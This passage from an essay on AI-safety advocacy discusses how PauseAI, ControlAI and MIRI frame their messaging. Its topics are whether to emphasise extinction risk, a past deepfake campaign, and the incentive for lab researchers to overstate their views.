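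The need for supporters can also lead campaigners to say less about extinction. One campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI had hoped that people who joined for other reasons would eventually share the group's main fear. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. This campaigner now thinks extinction should be prominent in everything PauseAI does.

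ControlAI once ran a campaign against deepfakes. Alfour says it was one of several short projects the group began with to start bringing in funding. A commenter suspected that ControlAI had never thought deepfakes were especially harmful and mainly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. If the commenter was right, ControlAI, which now criticises others for avoiding the subject of extinction, once did something similar for money and attention.

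Bluntness can itself be a tactic. MIRI says it is candid partly because many other groups already take the pragmatic approach, leaving a gap it is well placed to fill. Beautiful Trouble recommends that movements use insiders and outsiders together. Organisations that divide the work this way could agree about alignment and still make very different demands.

Bagiński and Buteau's proposal might create a new incentive to exaggerate. One commenter predicted that if the community expected lab researchers to speak out, peer pressure would push some into statements more extreme than their beliefs. A defender of the proposal replied that it was never meant to make anyone support something they don't believe, and that people aren't owed respect for staying silent. But researchers value their friends' respect, and one who called for a ban mainly to keep that respect would be overstating their belief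 to protect their standing, just as a cautious lobbyist understates theirs.
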